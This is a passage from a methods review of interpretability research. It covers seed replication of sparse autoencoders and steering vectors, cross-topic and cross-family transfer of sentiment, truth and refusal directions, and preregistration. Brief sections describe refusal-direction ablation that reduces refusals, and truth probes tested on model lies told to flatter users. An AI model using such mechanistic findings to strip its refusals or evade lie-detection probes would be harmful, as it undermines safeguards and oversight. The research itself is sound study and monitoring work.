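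*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author study of small models, applied this to nine seeds of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. McCann trained SAEs on the different seeds, compared their dictionaries, and used the SAE from one seed to reconstruct the activations of another. The reconstruction is measured by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average activation.

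| Comparison between seeds | Directly | After one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine between dictionary vectors, average in middle layers | 0.91 to 0.93 | not applicable |
| Explained variance of the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activations, average by layer | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Models trained from different seeds had learned almost the same features by the usual measure, the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors. But from the third layer onwards, SAEs trained on one seed completely failed to reconstruct another seed's activations. Applying a single rotation for each pair of models repaired the reconstruction.

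The fitted rotations looked random. McCann measured each one's distance from the identity matrix I, using ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the number of dimensions. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, which gives a distance of about √1024, or 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. This shows that an axis in one seed has, on average, no relation to the same axis in another. It is weaker evidence that the rotations are random in every respect, because any rotation with a trace near zero would give the same distance. McCann also compared the eigenvalues with those of random rotations and obtained p ≈ 1.000. However, the test assumes independent values, and a random rotation's eigenvalues are more evenly spaced than independent values would be, which pushes p towards 1.

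### Why the matching dictionaries are a puzzle

If the seeds differ by a random rotation, their dictionaries should not match, because a feature's vector in one model would be rotated in the other and end up nearly perpendicular to the original. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.16, whereas McCann found more than 0.9. The proposed explanation is that the dictionary vectors agree while the part of the SAE that detects features reads from a rotated frame, but this doesn't explain why the dictionary vectors would agree.

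A more likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random numbers. Paulo and Belrose say that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect this is why another team could match features across layers. McCann does not report the SAEs' seeds. If they all started with the same dictionary and training moved its vectors only a little, the dictionaries would match whichever models the SAEs were trained on. SAEs can work fairly well even with so little change. In the comparison described earlier, versions with some weights frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones. Anyone with the code could test this explanation by retraining the SAEs from different seeds and repeating the comparison.

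The repaired reconstruction is also less informative than it looks. In a smaller model that McCann studied, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well if they have roughly the right mean and covariance, which a rotation that aligns two models' activations will usually give them. A better test is whether the same features activate on the same text. The rotation improved this agreement a great deal, but the average correlations were still only 0.25 to 0.44, and McCann acknowledges that no rotation captures the full correspondence between features.

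McCann also built three difference-of-means vectors in one Pythia seed, including a sentiment vector from 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, and added them unchanged to the other seeds. They changed the other seeds' predictions between 1.8 and 10 times as much as those of the original seed. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures only the size of a change in predictions, so the result doesn't show that a vector for positive sentiment made another model more negative. When two seeds' activation spaces differ by a random rotation, a vector moved from one to the other without being rotated to match is effectively random, so the result shows only that the vector disturbed the model.

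McCann recommends rotating the vector before adding it, and states in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but reports no experiment that tests this. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) ran a similar test, using Procrustes to translate steering vectors between different language models. The translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on its faithfulness measure than vectors built in the target model. This result is encouraging for directions in general, but it doesn't show whether a sentiment vector would still work when moved between Pythia seeds.

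McCann's study also set four numerical pass marks in advance, but this offers less protection than one might expect. As McCann acknowledges, three of the four checks were bound to pass for the main small model. One compared the model's weights with a specification that was a rewritten copy of the model. The other two compared measured effects with predictions that had to equal them mathematically, apart from rounding. The fourth check narrowly failed. McCann also repeated the first three checks between seeds, where a pass was not guaranteed, and they failed.

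A researcher with a sentiment vector can avoid most of these problems by building a new vector in each seed from the same labelled reviews, then comparing the vectors' scores on held-out reviews and near-misses. This needs no rotation. A rotation is useful for testing the stronger claim that the two vectors are the same direction. The researcher should fit it on unrelated text, so that sentiment in the test reviews can't influence the fit, and then compare the rotated vector with the new one.

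### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that a sentiment direction passes the whole set of tests in three out of three seeds. If it would pass in a share p of all runs of this recipe, the chance of three passes in a row is p³. With p at 0.36, that is 0.047, so a share of 36% or lower would produce the result less than 5% of the time. In general, success in all n runs gives a 95% lower bound of

p ≥ 0.05^(1/n).

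| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the share of runs that show the effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

These are lower bounds, and the true share may well be close to 100%. But three successes could still occur even if most runs lack the effect. One failure in nine runs lowers the bound from 72% to 57%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the researcher defined "pass" beforehand, and that all failed runs were reported. For the sentiment neuron, three training runs produced a strongly predictive unit, which suggests a bound of 37%. But the idea came from the first run, so only the other two tested it, and two successes give a bound of 22%. If other people tried and failed without publishing, even 22% is too high.

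Small samples of seeds can also miss unusual runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, for a total of ten per size with the originals. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Results were mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually poor accuracy. A random sample of three of those ten runs would miss both outliers 47% of the time, and a sample of five would miss them 22% of the time.

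Few developers release several seeds of a large model, so a bound of 72% cannot be established for most of the systems people care about. The bound also applies only to further runs of the same training recipe, so another model family needs its own test.

### What checkpoints can show

The 154 checkpoints that Pythia provides for each run count as one replication, because each checkpoint continues training from the weights of the one before. If an accident in the starting weights put sentiment in one neuron, it would be there at every later checkpoint too. The lower bound for one run is therefore 5%, not the 98% that the formula would give with n = 154.

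Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds levelled off at about 0.5 by step 10,000, while agreement between a run's checkpoints and its final answers kept rising until the end of training. Comparing late checkpoints therefore underestimates how much a model would change if someone retrained it with a different seed.

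Checkpoints show how a single run developed. Van der Wal and colleagues probed for seven properties, including sentiment, and for most of them accuracy began to improve at about step 1,000 and levelled off at about step 10,000 in the larger models. A sentiment direction that appeared long after the model could judge reviews would be a poor explanation of that ability. A direction that appeared earlier might explain it, but the timing wouldn't prove this, since many other things develop over the same period.

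Comparing checkpoints can also show that a direction has moved. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run at one layer. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.91 at its own checkpoint had −0.86 at the other, and a rotation raised this to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, so by the formula above, the average cosine between an axis and its rotated version was 0.72. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it is reason enough to rebuild a sentiment vector at each checkpoint instead of reusing the old one.

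Stability late in training is also ambiguous. A direction may stop moving because the model has converged on it, or because training is barely changing anything in the model. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the angle between probes for consecutive checkpoints fell to about 20° by the end of training, but it roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps.

The strongest design tests several seeds at multiple checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this for attention heads that may help a model interpret ambiguous words. Its main analysis covers two Pythia models, then repeats the procedure on nine seeds of the smaller one at all 154 checkpoints. This gives 1,386 networks to measure, but n in the calculation above is still nine.

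## Repeating the test on new topics and model families

A sentiment direction that appears in every seed of Pythia could still fail on restaurant reviews or have no counterpart in Llama. Researchers have tested three single-direction claims, about sentiment, truth and refusal, on new topics and other model families. They have usually found a direction again, but the claim that a model has only one for each concept has held up much less well.

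### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled a short film-review template with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They found a sentiment direction using several methods, including k-means, which clusters activations without using labels. With only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, the line between the two cluster centres was a usable sentiment direction. They also trained a linear probe and used DAS, which searches for a direction with a large patching effect.

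The five methods found largely similar directions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, reports cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 between these directions in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and at most 0.024 between any of them and a random direction. The sentiment direction also tracks more than individual words. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the negated word's score usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers.

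The main causal tests used film reviews that the models had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Test of the DAS direction | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, template reviews | Pythia-1.4B | 100% of answers flipped |
| Patching, Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | Pythia-1.4B | 53.5% of answers flipped |
| Ablation, SST | Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy fell to 62% |
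| Ablation, IMDb | Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy fell to 57% |

Patching random directions flipped at most 0.6% of answers, and ablating them changed SST accuracy by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on SST (38 of 50 points) and 86% on IMDb (43 of 50). This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction. But some above-chance accuracy remained, so either the model has other sources of sentiment or the estimated direction is slightly inaccurate.

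How much the direction appears to affect answers also depends on how researchers find it. On SST, the k-means, probe and difference-of-means directions flipped only 15% to 17% of answers, although they had looked very similar to the DAS direction. DAS may exaggerate the direction's role here, as it did in other models.

A test at commas gave more reassuring results. Pythia-2.8B accumulates sentiment information at punctuation marks as well as at emotional words. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered SST accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the entire activation at commas with its average lowered it by 19. This one direction therefore seems to account for nearly all the information the model uses at commas for this task.

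Tigges and colleagues report that their findings replicate in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models, which is good evidence across model families. There is less evidence across topics, because the template, SST and IMDb are all about films. For other subjects, the evidence is mainly that the most extreme scores on ordinary web text matched GPT-4's sentiment labels over 90% of the time. This supports the claim that sentiment can be read from the direction on new topics, but not that the model uses the direction there.

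### Truth without labels

The search for a truth direction began with an attempt to avoid labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". They then looked for a direction that gave the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

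(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues also found that the direction transferred between unrelated tasks, and suggested that models may have a task-independent representation of truth.

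Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can have a loss of exactly zero without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether the question contains the word "banana", by setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent.

This also happened in practice. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied CCS and two other label-free methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word, as did CCS from many of its random starting points. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods sorted the prompts by her opinion rather than the review's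 sentiment.

The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but the added word was more prominent. The objection is that label-free methods give no way to tell which direction they have found. It does not show that a truth direction is missing. Labels stop a probe from learning a random word, but the probe can still learn something that correlates with truth in its training data.

### Truth and the word "not"

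Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained on labeled true and false statements failed on negated versions of the same statements. Marks and Tegmark then reported linear truth directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues proposed two directions instead of one to explain the failures on negation.

A simplified version of the two-direction account shows why a probe might fail. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else, suppose the activation is

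x = t·g + t·n·h,

where g and h are perpendicular. Affirmative statements then lie along g + h, and negated ones along g − h. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the direction g + h, on which a negated statement scores t(‖g‖² − ‖h‖²). The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than h, does no better than guessing if they are equally long, and gets everything backwards if h is longer.

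Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the general truth direction g and the polarity-dependent direction h changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, h explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, g explained more of this variation than h, and probes transferred well to negated statements.

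This matters for a disagreement about whether some models lack a consistent truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics.

| Models | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
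| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. To check that the probes alone could not produce this result, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

The trend with capability is plausible, but the study tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was around layer 12, where g and h are about equally strong, so its two failures may be due more to the layer than to the model. The pass mark is also low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite being nearly useless for detecting false statements.

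### New topics, formats and kinds of lying

Later tests used data less similar to the training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. The researchers then tested the probes on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the instruction.

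The table gives AUROC on new examples of the training task and on a different task.

| Trained on | Tested on | Training task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities (layers 4 to 10) | Negated statements about cities | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | Near 1 | 0.57 |
| One of five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
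| Statements made under a "be dishonest" prompt | The five kinds of truth | Above 0.95 | About 0.28 |

The first two rows come from Poulis and colleagues and the last two from Ying and colleagues. An excellent score on new examples from the training task is therefore almost no evidence that a probe will work on a different task. How similar two topics seem to a person also doesn't predict how well a probe transfers between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities, but a probe trained on counting two cities failed at counting five.

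A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so truth was readable there, but along a different direction from the one that had failed. Changing the prompt's format can also change the direction. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one Poulis and colleagues had found without the question.

In other cases, the information itself becomes harder for probes to extract. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families on true and false statements altered by typing errors, changed word order, negation, or translation into French and Spanish. As the statements became less like the models' usual training text, probes became worse at separating true from false, even when they had been trained on the same kind of alteration. For a Llama model,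 this happened on all four datasets.

Further training of the same model can also weaken transfer. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected lies told to agree with the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. Anyone who tests a truth direction in a base model should test it again after chat training.

### A direction that works everywhere

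Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as a probe trained only on that domain. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, and that probes trained on narrow datasets fail to find it.

A probe of this kind could also be a mixture of unrelated directions. Suppose that true and false statements about geography have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that honest and sycophantic answers have activations (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on either domain alone does no better than guessing on the other. But the direction (1, 1) classifies both sets correctly, even though the model has two separate signals and no general one. With 8,192 dimensions, there is room for many such combinations. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations like this.

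Their steering results fit that possibility. In Llama-8B, domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, roughly a 5% rise and a 7% fall in the odds, and the test covered only factual questions.

The evidence against a single truth direction is much stronger. The researchers found a direction that worked across all the domains, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each had high accuracy across the domains. After removing these and other shared directions, the researchers still found directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in the rest. So a probe can find a truth direction in this model, but that direction is far from unique.

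### Refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Suppressing it made models refuse less, and amplifying it made them refuse even harmless requests. The claim attracted a lot of attention because refusals look so varied.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and tasks the model cannot do. For each category, they built a difference-of-means vector from the activations just before the model's answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

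If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of c, the projection of one onto the other has length |c| and accounts for a fraction c² of the original vector's squared length.

| Cosine | Angle | Shared squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89° | 0.04% |
| 0.4 | 66° | 16% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 36% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 56% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% |

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are far from identical, since three-quarters of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other. But 0.5 is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, which is 1/√3584, or about 0.017.

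But random directions in the whole space may be the wrong comparison. Most of the 11 vectors subtract the average for the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes them more alike. Suppose that two refusal categories have average activations a₁ and a₂, that the harmless prompts have average b, and that these three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Then

(a₁ − b)·(a₂ − b) = ‖b‖²,

and each difference has squared length 2‖b‖², so the cosine is exactly 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common would get the typical value in the study. Real averages will not be perpendicular like this, but the example shows that the cosines alone are weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

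The choice of token also affects how large a cosine chance can produce. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations just before the answer vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four chat models. With 15 dimensions, the typical cosine between unrelated directions rises to 0.26. For three of the models, Reblitz-Richardson also drew random directions that matched how the activations vary, and the 95th percentile of their cosines was between 0.41 and 0.51. Gemma was not among these models, but if it behaves similarly, a cosine of 0.5 could be close to what chance produces at that token.

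Noise from small samples makes the cosine between two vectors too low. Researchers can estimate each vector's reliability r by building it twice from separate halves of the data, comparing the two versions, and correcting for the smaller samples. The corrected cosine is the measured one divided by √(r₁r₂). If both reliabilities are 0.7, a measured cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.71.

Reblitz-Richardson reports that in OLMo-3, the chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. The chance value was 0.012, the 95th percentile for matched random directions was 0.070, and both vectors had a reliability of 0.99. The two directions are therefore related, but only weakly, with about 2% of squared length in common.

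### Different directions, similar behaviour

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided using a shared comparison group. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something the model could not know, another asked for something safety policy rules out, and each had its own harmless control. In six models from three families, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is better evidence of a shared component, although choosing the best layer raises the figure somewhat.

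The paper also reports that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them. This restates the cosine between the two directions, because for two vectors with cosine c, the projection is always √((1 + c)/2). The high values don't show that the directions are nearly identical, since even perpendicular vectors would score 0.71.

Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals and their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals and their controls. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference. Accuracy also depends on each probe's cut-off, which may explain part of the gap.

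Joad and colleagues steered three models along their 11 directions. With most of the directions, stronger steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by objecting on moral grounds or by saying that it was not human.

At the strengths in the main results, however, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds of request whichever direction the researchers used, which left little room for differences to show. Qwen was also an exception in one case, because the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering.

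Distinct directions can have similar effects if they share a component. Suppose each direction is (s + tᵢ)/√2, where s is common to all the directions, tᵢ is specific to category i, and s and the tᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and steering along either adds the same amount of s. If s determines whether the model refuses and tᵢ affects the wording, all the directions will produce similar refusal rates. Joad and colleagues found SAE features that support this explanation, with a small set common to all the categories and many others specific to a few.

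The ablation results count against a single refusal direction. Without the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. This evidence favours a shared component plus other components. Similar behaviour under steering is not enough to show that two directions are the same.

Refusal may also depend on different information in different model families, so finding a refusal direction in two models does not show that refusal works the same way in both. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched harmful and harmless requests. In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal for harm, while in Llama-3.1 it responded to a much broader range of moral content. The result for Qwen was unclear, and for GPT-OSS-20B the study has only correlational evidence that refusal follows harm. The samples were small (42 pairs for OLMo),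 so the contrast between families needs replication.

### How to run the replication

A researcher with a sentiment direction from film reviews could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the recipe: the labelled examples, the token, the method for building the vector and the rule for choosing a layer.
2. Hold out whole topics and formats, such as all restaurant reviews, all private messages and all text with negation.
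3. Apply the same recipe from the start in each model family, including the choice of layer.
4. Report every model tried, including failures, and count a base model and its chat version as one family.
5. Test whether a direction exists separately from whether it is the only one.

For each topic, it helps to compare a probe trained on the other topics with one trained on the topic itself. The AUROC values below are invented.

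| Held-out topic | Trained on other topics | Trained on this topic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.94 | 0.96 | The direction transfers |
| Political news | 0.58 | 0.93 | Sentiment is readable along another direction |
| Court judgments | 0.55 | 0.57 | Little sentiment is readable with a linear probe |

Without the third column, the failures on news and court judgments would look the same. A probe trained on all the topics at once can't replace the second column, because it has already seen the topic it is tested on.

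Cosines between topics can help to explain a failure, but they are a poor substitute for testing transfer. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines between truth probes accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it accounted for 98%. For two probes w₁ and w₂ and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

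which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998, because the axis on which they disagree barely varies. The weighted version still needs a probe trained on the new topic, so it explains transfer better than it forecasts it.

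A claim that a model family has a sentiment direction requires a direction that works on held-out topics and beats suitable null models there. A claim that it is the only one also requires that a new probe, trained on what remains after the direction is removed, do no better than the null models. The model itself should also lose its ability to judge sentiment when the direction is ablated. The sentiment direction reported in Pythia comes fairly close to meeting this standard on film reviews, which supports calling it "a direction that carries most of the effect on film reviews" but not yet "the sentiment direction".

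## Writing predictions that can fail and registering them in advance

Researchers can run every test described so far and still mislead themselves if they decide afterwards what counts as passing. They can guard against this by wording the claim so that some result would refute it, and by recording the claim, the test and the pass mark in a preregistration before they see the data that will test the claim.

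### From a vague claim to one that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) start with a vague hypothesis about feature-selective neurons (neurons that respond mainly to one property, such as curves) and improve it in three steps. The table applies the same steps to a sentiment direction v.

| Step | Feature-selective neurons | Direction v |
|---|---|---|
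| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function | v encodes sentiment |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, such neurons exist | If v encodes sentiment, positive reviews score higher on v than negative ones |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating such neurons lowers accuracy | If the model uses v to judge reviews, ablating v makes its judgements worse |
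| Strong | Ablating curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity | Ablating v lowers the model's AUROC by at least 0.10 on reviews without exclamation marks |

Nobody can test the first version, because neither "foundation" nor its opposite has a definite meaning. The second makes a prediction, but a success would be weak evidence, since some selective neurons would exist by chance and they could exist even if selectivity didn't matter. The third specifies a cause, an experiment and an outcome. The strong version also includes a prediction from a rival hypothesis. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating a direction for curves should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

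Even Leavitt and Morcos's strong version doesn't say how much accuracy should fall, so a fall of a tenth of a point would fit it. They also say that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, although they point out in the same paper that ablating single neurons cannot test whether selectivity is sufficient.

A more exact version of the sentiment prediction is that ablating v will lower the AUROC of the model's own answers by at least 0.10 on reviews without exclamation marks. The claim fails if the 95% interval for the fall lies entirely below 0.10. If v instead tracks exclamation marks, ablating it should barely change the AUROC on these reviews. Leaving out exclamation marks matters most, because on ordinary reviews the AUROC should fall under either explanation.

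### How many choices a small study contains

Simmons and colleagues (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that people can make while collecting and analysing data. A modest steering study of a sentiment vector might offer these:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Layer | 12 |
| Token position (last token, full stops, average of all tokens) | 3 |
| Steering strength | 4 |
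| Dataset | 3 |
| Metric | 3 |
| Seed to report | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 3,888 combinations, and five ways of building the vector would raise the total to 19,440. As in the search through BERT's neurons, about 5% of the analyses would pass at p < 0.05 by chance. Many of them would be nearly identical, but even 14 independent analyses give a 51% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51).

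The choice of which outcome to predict can change a study's conclusion. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

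In another case, a preprocessing choice changed the sign of the result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied whether larger language models represent captions more like the way vision models represent the matching images. Across five BLOOMZ models, the average rank correlation between size and one measure of similarity was 0.70 when they clipped extreme activations before rescaling, and −1.00 when they did not.

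Results can also depend on when they are measured. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) inserted a short passage into the training data of small GPT-2 models at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it measurably better than models that had seen a different one, in all eight seeds and for both passages tested. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect the difference. A study that measured at only one of these points would have missed either the early difference or the later failure to detect it.

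Jessica thinks most of the bias is unintentional, because people try harder with methods they are invested in. For example, they may tune their own method carefully and leave the baseline at its default settings.

### Keeping exploration and confirmation apart

In exploratory work, a researcher can look at anything, change the method and follow up surprises to arrive at a hypothesis. Confirmatory work then tests that hypothesis by applying one fixed analysis to data that played no part in forming it. Using the same film reviews for both would repeat the non-independence error.

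Interpretability researchers rarely know the right layer or vector in advance, so they would mostly be guessing if they had to register these at the outset. The protocol that Jessica describes avoids a similar problem in predictive modelling by splitting the registration into two stages. Before training a model, researchers record the learning problem, the variables, how the dataset is constructed, the metrics and the baselines. After training and validation, but before opening the test data, they record the prediction method and the training details.

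To test a sentiment direction, a researcher would first fix the meaning of "positive", the held-out topics, the metric and the comparison vectors. They would then explore film reviews to choose the layer, token and strength, and add these choices to the registration before running the model on any restaurant reviews.

The proposal includes a study in which six doctoral students used the protocol to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to be specific about metrics and data transformations. When asked afterwards what they would have tried if their test scores had been disappointing, three of the six described steps that could have made the scores misleading unless fully reported, such as retuning the model and using the test data again. The students had just heard why preregistration matters, so a preregistration form alone will not prevent overfitting.

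Speck and Shepard's study is a good example of a small registration. They trained 32 models under four conditions, with eight seeds each, and registered one main comparison, between a passage about a real person who appears four times in the training data and a passage about an invented person. The outcome was the loss barrier, which is roughly how much the loss rises along a straight line between the weights of a model that saw the passage and those of a twin that did not. Because they had only one confirmatory test, they did not need to correct for multiple comparisons.

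The two passages differed by 0.0068 on this measure, with p = 0.509. Speck and Shepard report a minimum detectable effect of 0.032, which is the smallest difference the study had a good chance of finding. The null result is therefore evidence against differences much larger than 0.032, but not against smaller ones.

They also disclose that they changed their interpretation after seeing the result. They had registered the comparison as a test of true against false text, but later described it as a test of whether the training data mentions the subject. The test and the numbers stayed the same, but the one pair of passages can't distinguish between the two interpretations. The same could happen with a sentiment vector. A registration can fix every number without fixing the concept's label, so the design has to include the rival label too.

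### Three registered studies

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) makes the most ambitious proposal, a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate. A researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism and registers it before generating the test data. They then run interventions at several strengths, with controls. Finally, they freeze all settings and test whether the claim itself holds under new conditions.

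Bugaud applied preregistration to Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, and to dimensions of their state that do not vary with the input. Blind predictions for 300 new models had an AUROC of 0.97. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which shows that the thresholds were strict enough to reject hypotheses. Training 300 new models is practical only for very small networks, so researchers studying large language models will have to rely on a few random seeds and on new data.

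In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) applied strict rules with a few seeds to study a small language model that learns to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" but goes back to "he" later in the same training run. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, so reporting only the successes would have made the paper look far more convincing.

One of the failed predictions was that a different rule, the choice of "an" before a vowel, would survive when the training data contained about as much evidence against it as for it. To pass, at least two of three seeds had to end with an accuracy of 0.8 or more, but they ended at 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55. Li and Sreedhar argue that the result roughly fits their wider account, but they still score it as a failure.

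The unscoreable category applies to results that support a prediction as well as those that count against it. In one experiment, researchers weakened the "she" rule by editing the training text, and the rule disappeared in all three seeds, as predicted. But in two seeds the edit had also damaged unrelated abilities, so the researchers gave no verdict, following a check they had written in advance.

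Li and Sreedhar also banned adding seeds after a verdict, except through a dated amendment made before anyone reads the results for those seeds. Suppose a researcher tests an effect at the 5% level and, if the result isn't significant, doubles the number of seeds and tests again. The chance of a false positive rises to roughly 8%, and it keeps rising with each further attempt.

The researchers trained models with three more seeds for a later replication but have not evaluated them. They have registered two predictions about these models and will score each prediction once. This keeps the replication data untouched, although readers have to trust that nobody has looked at it.

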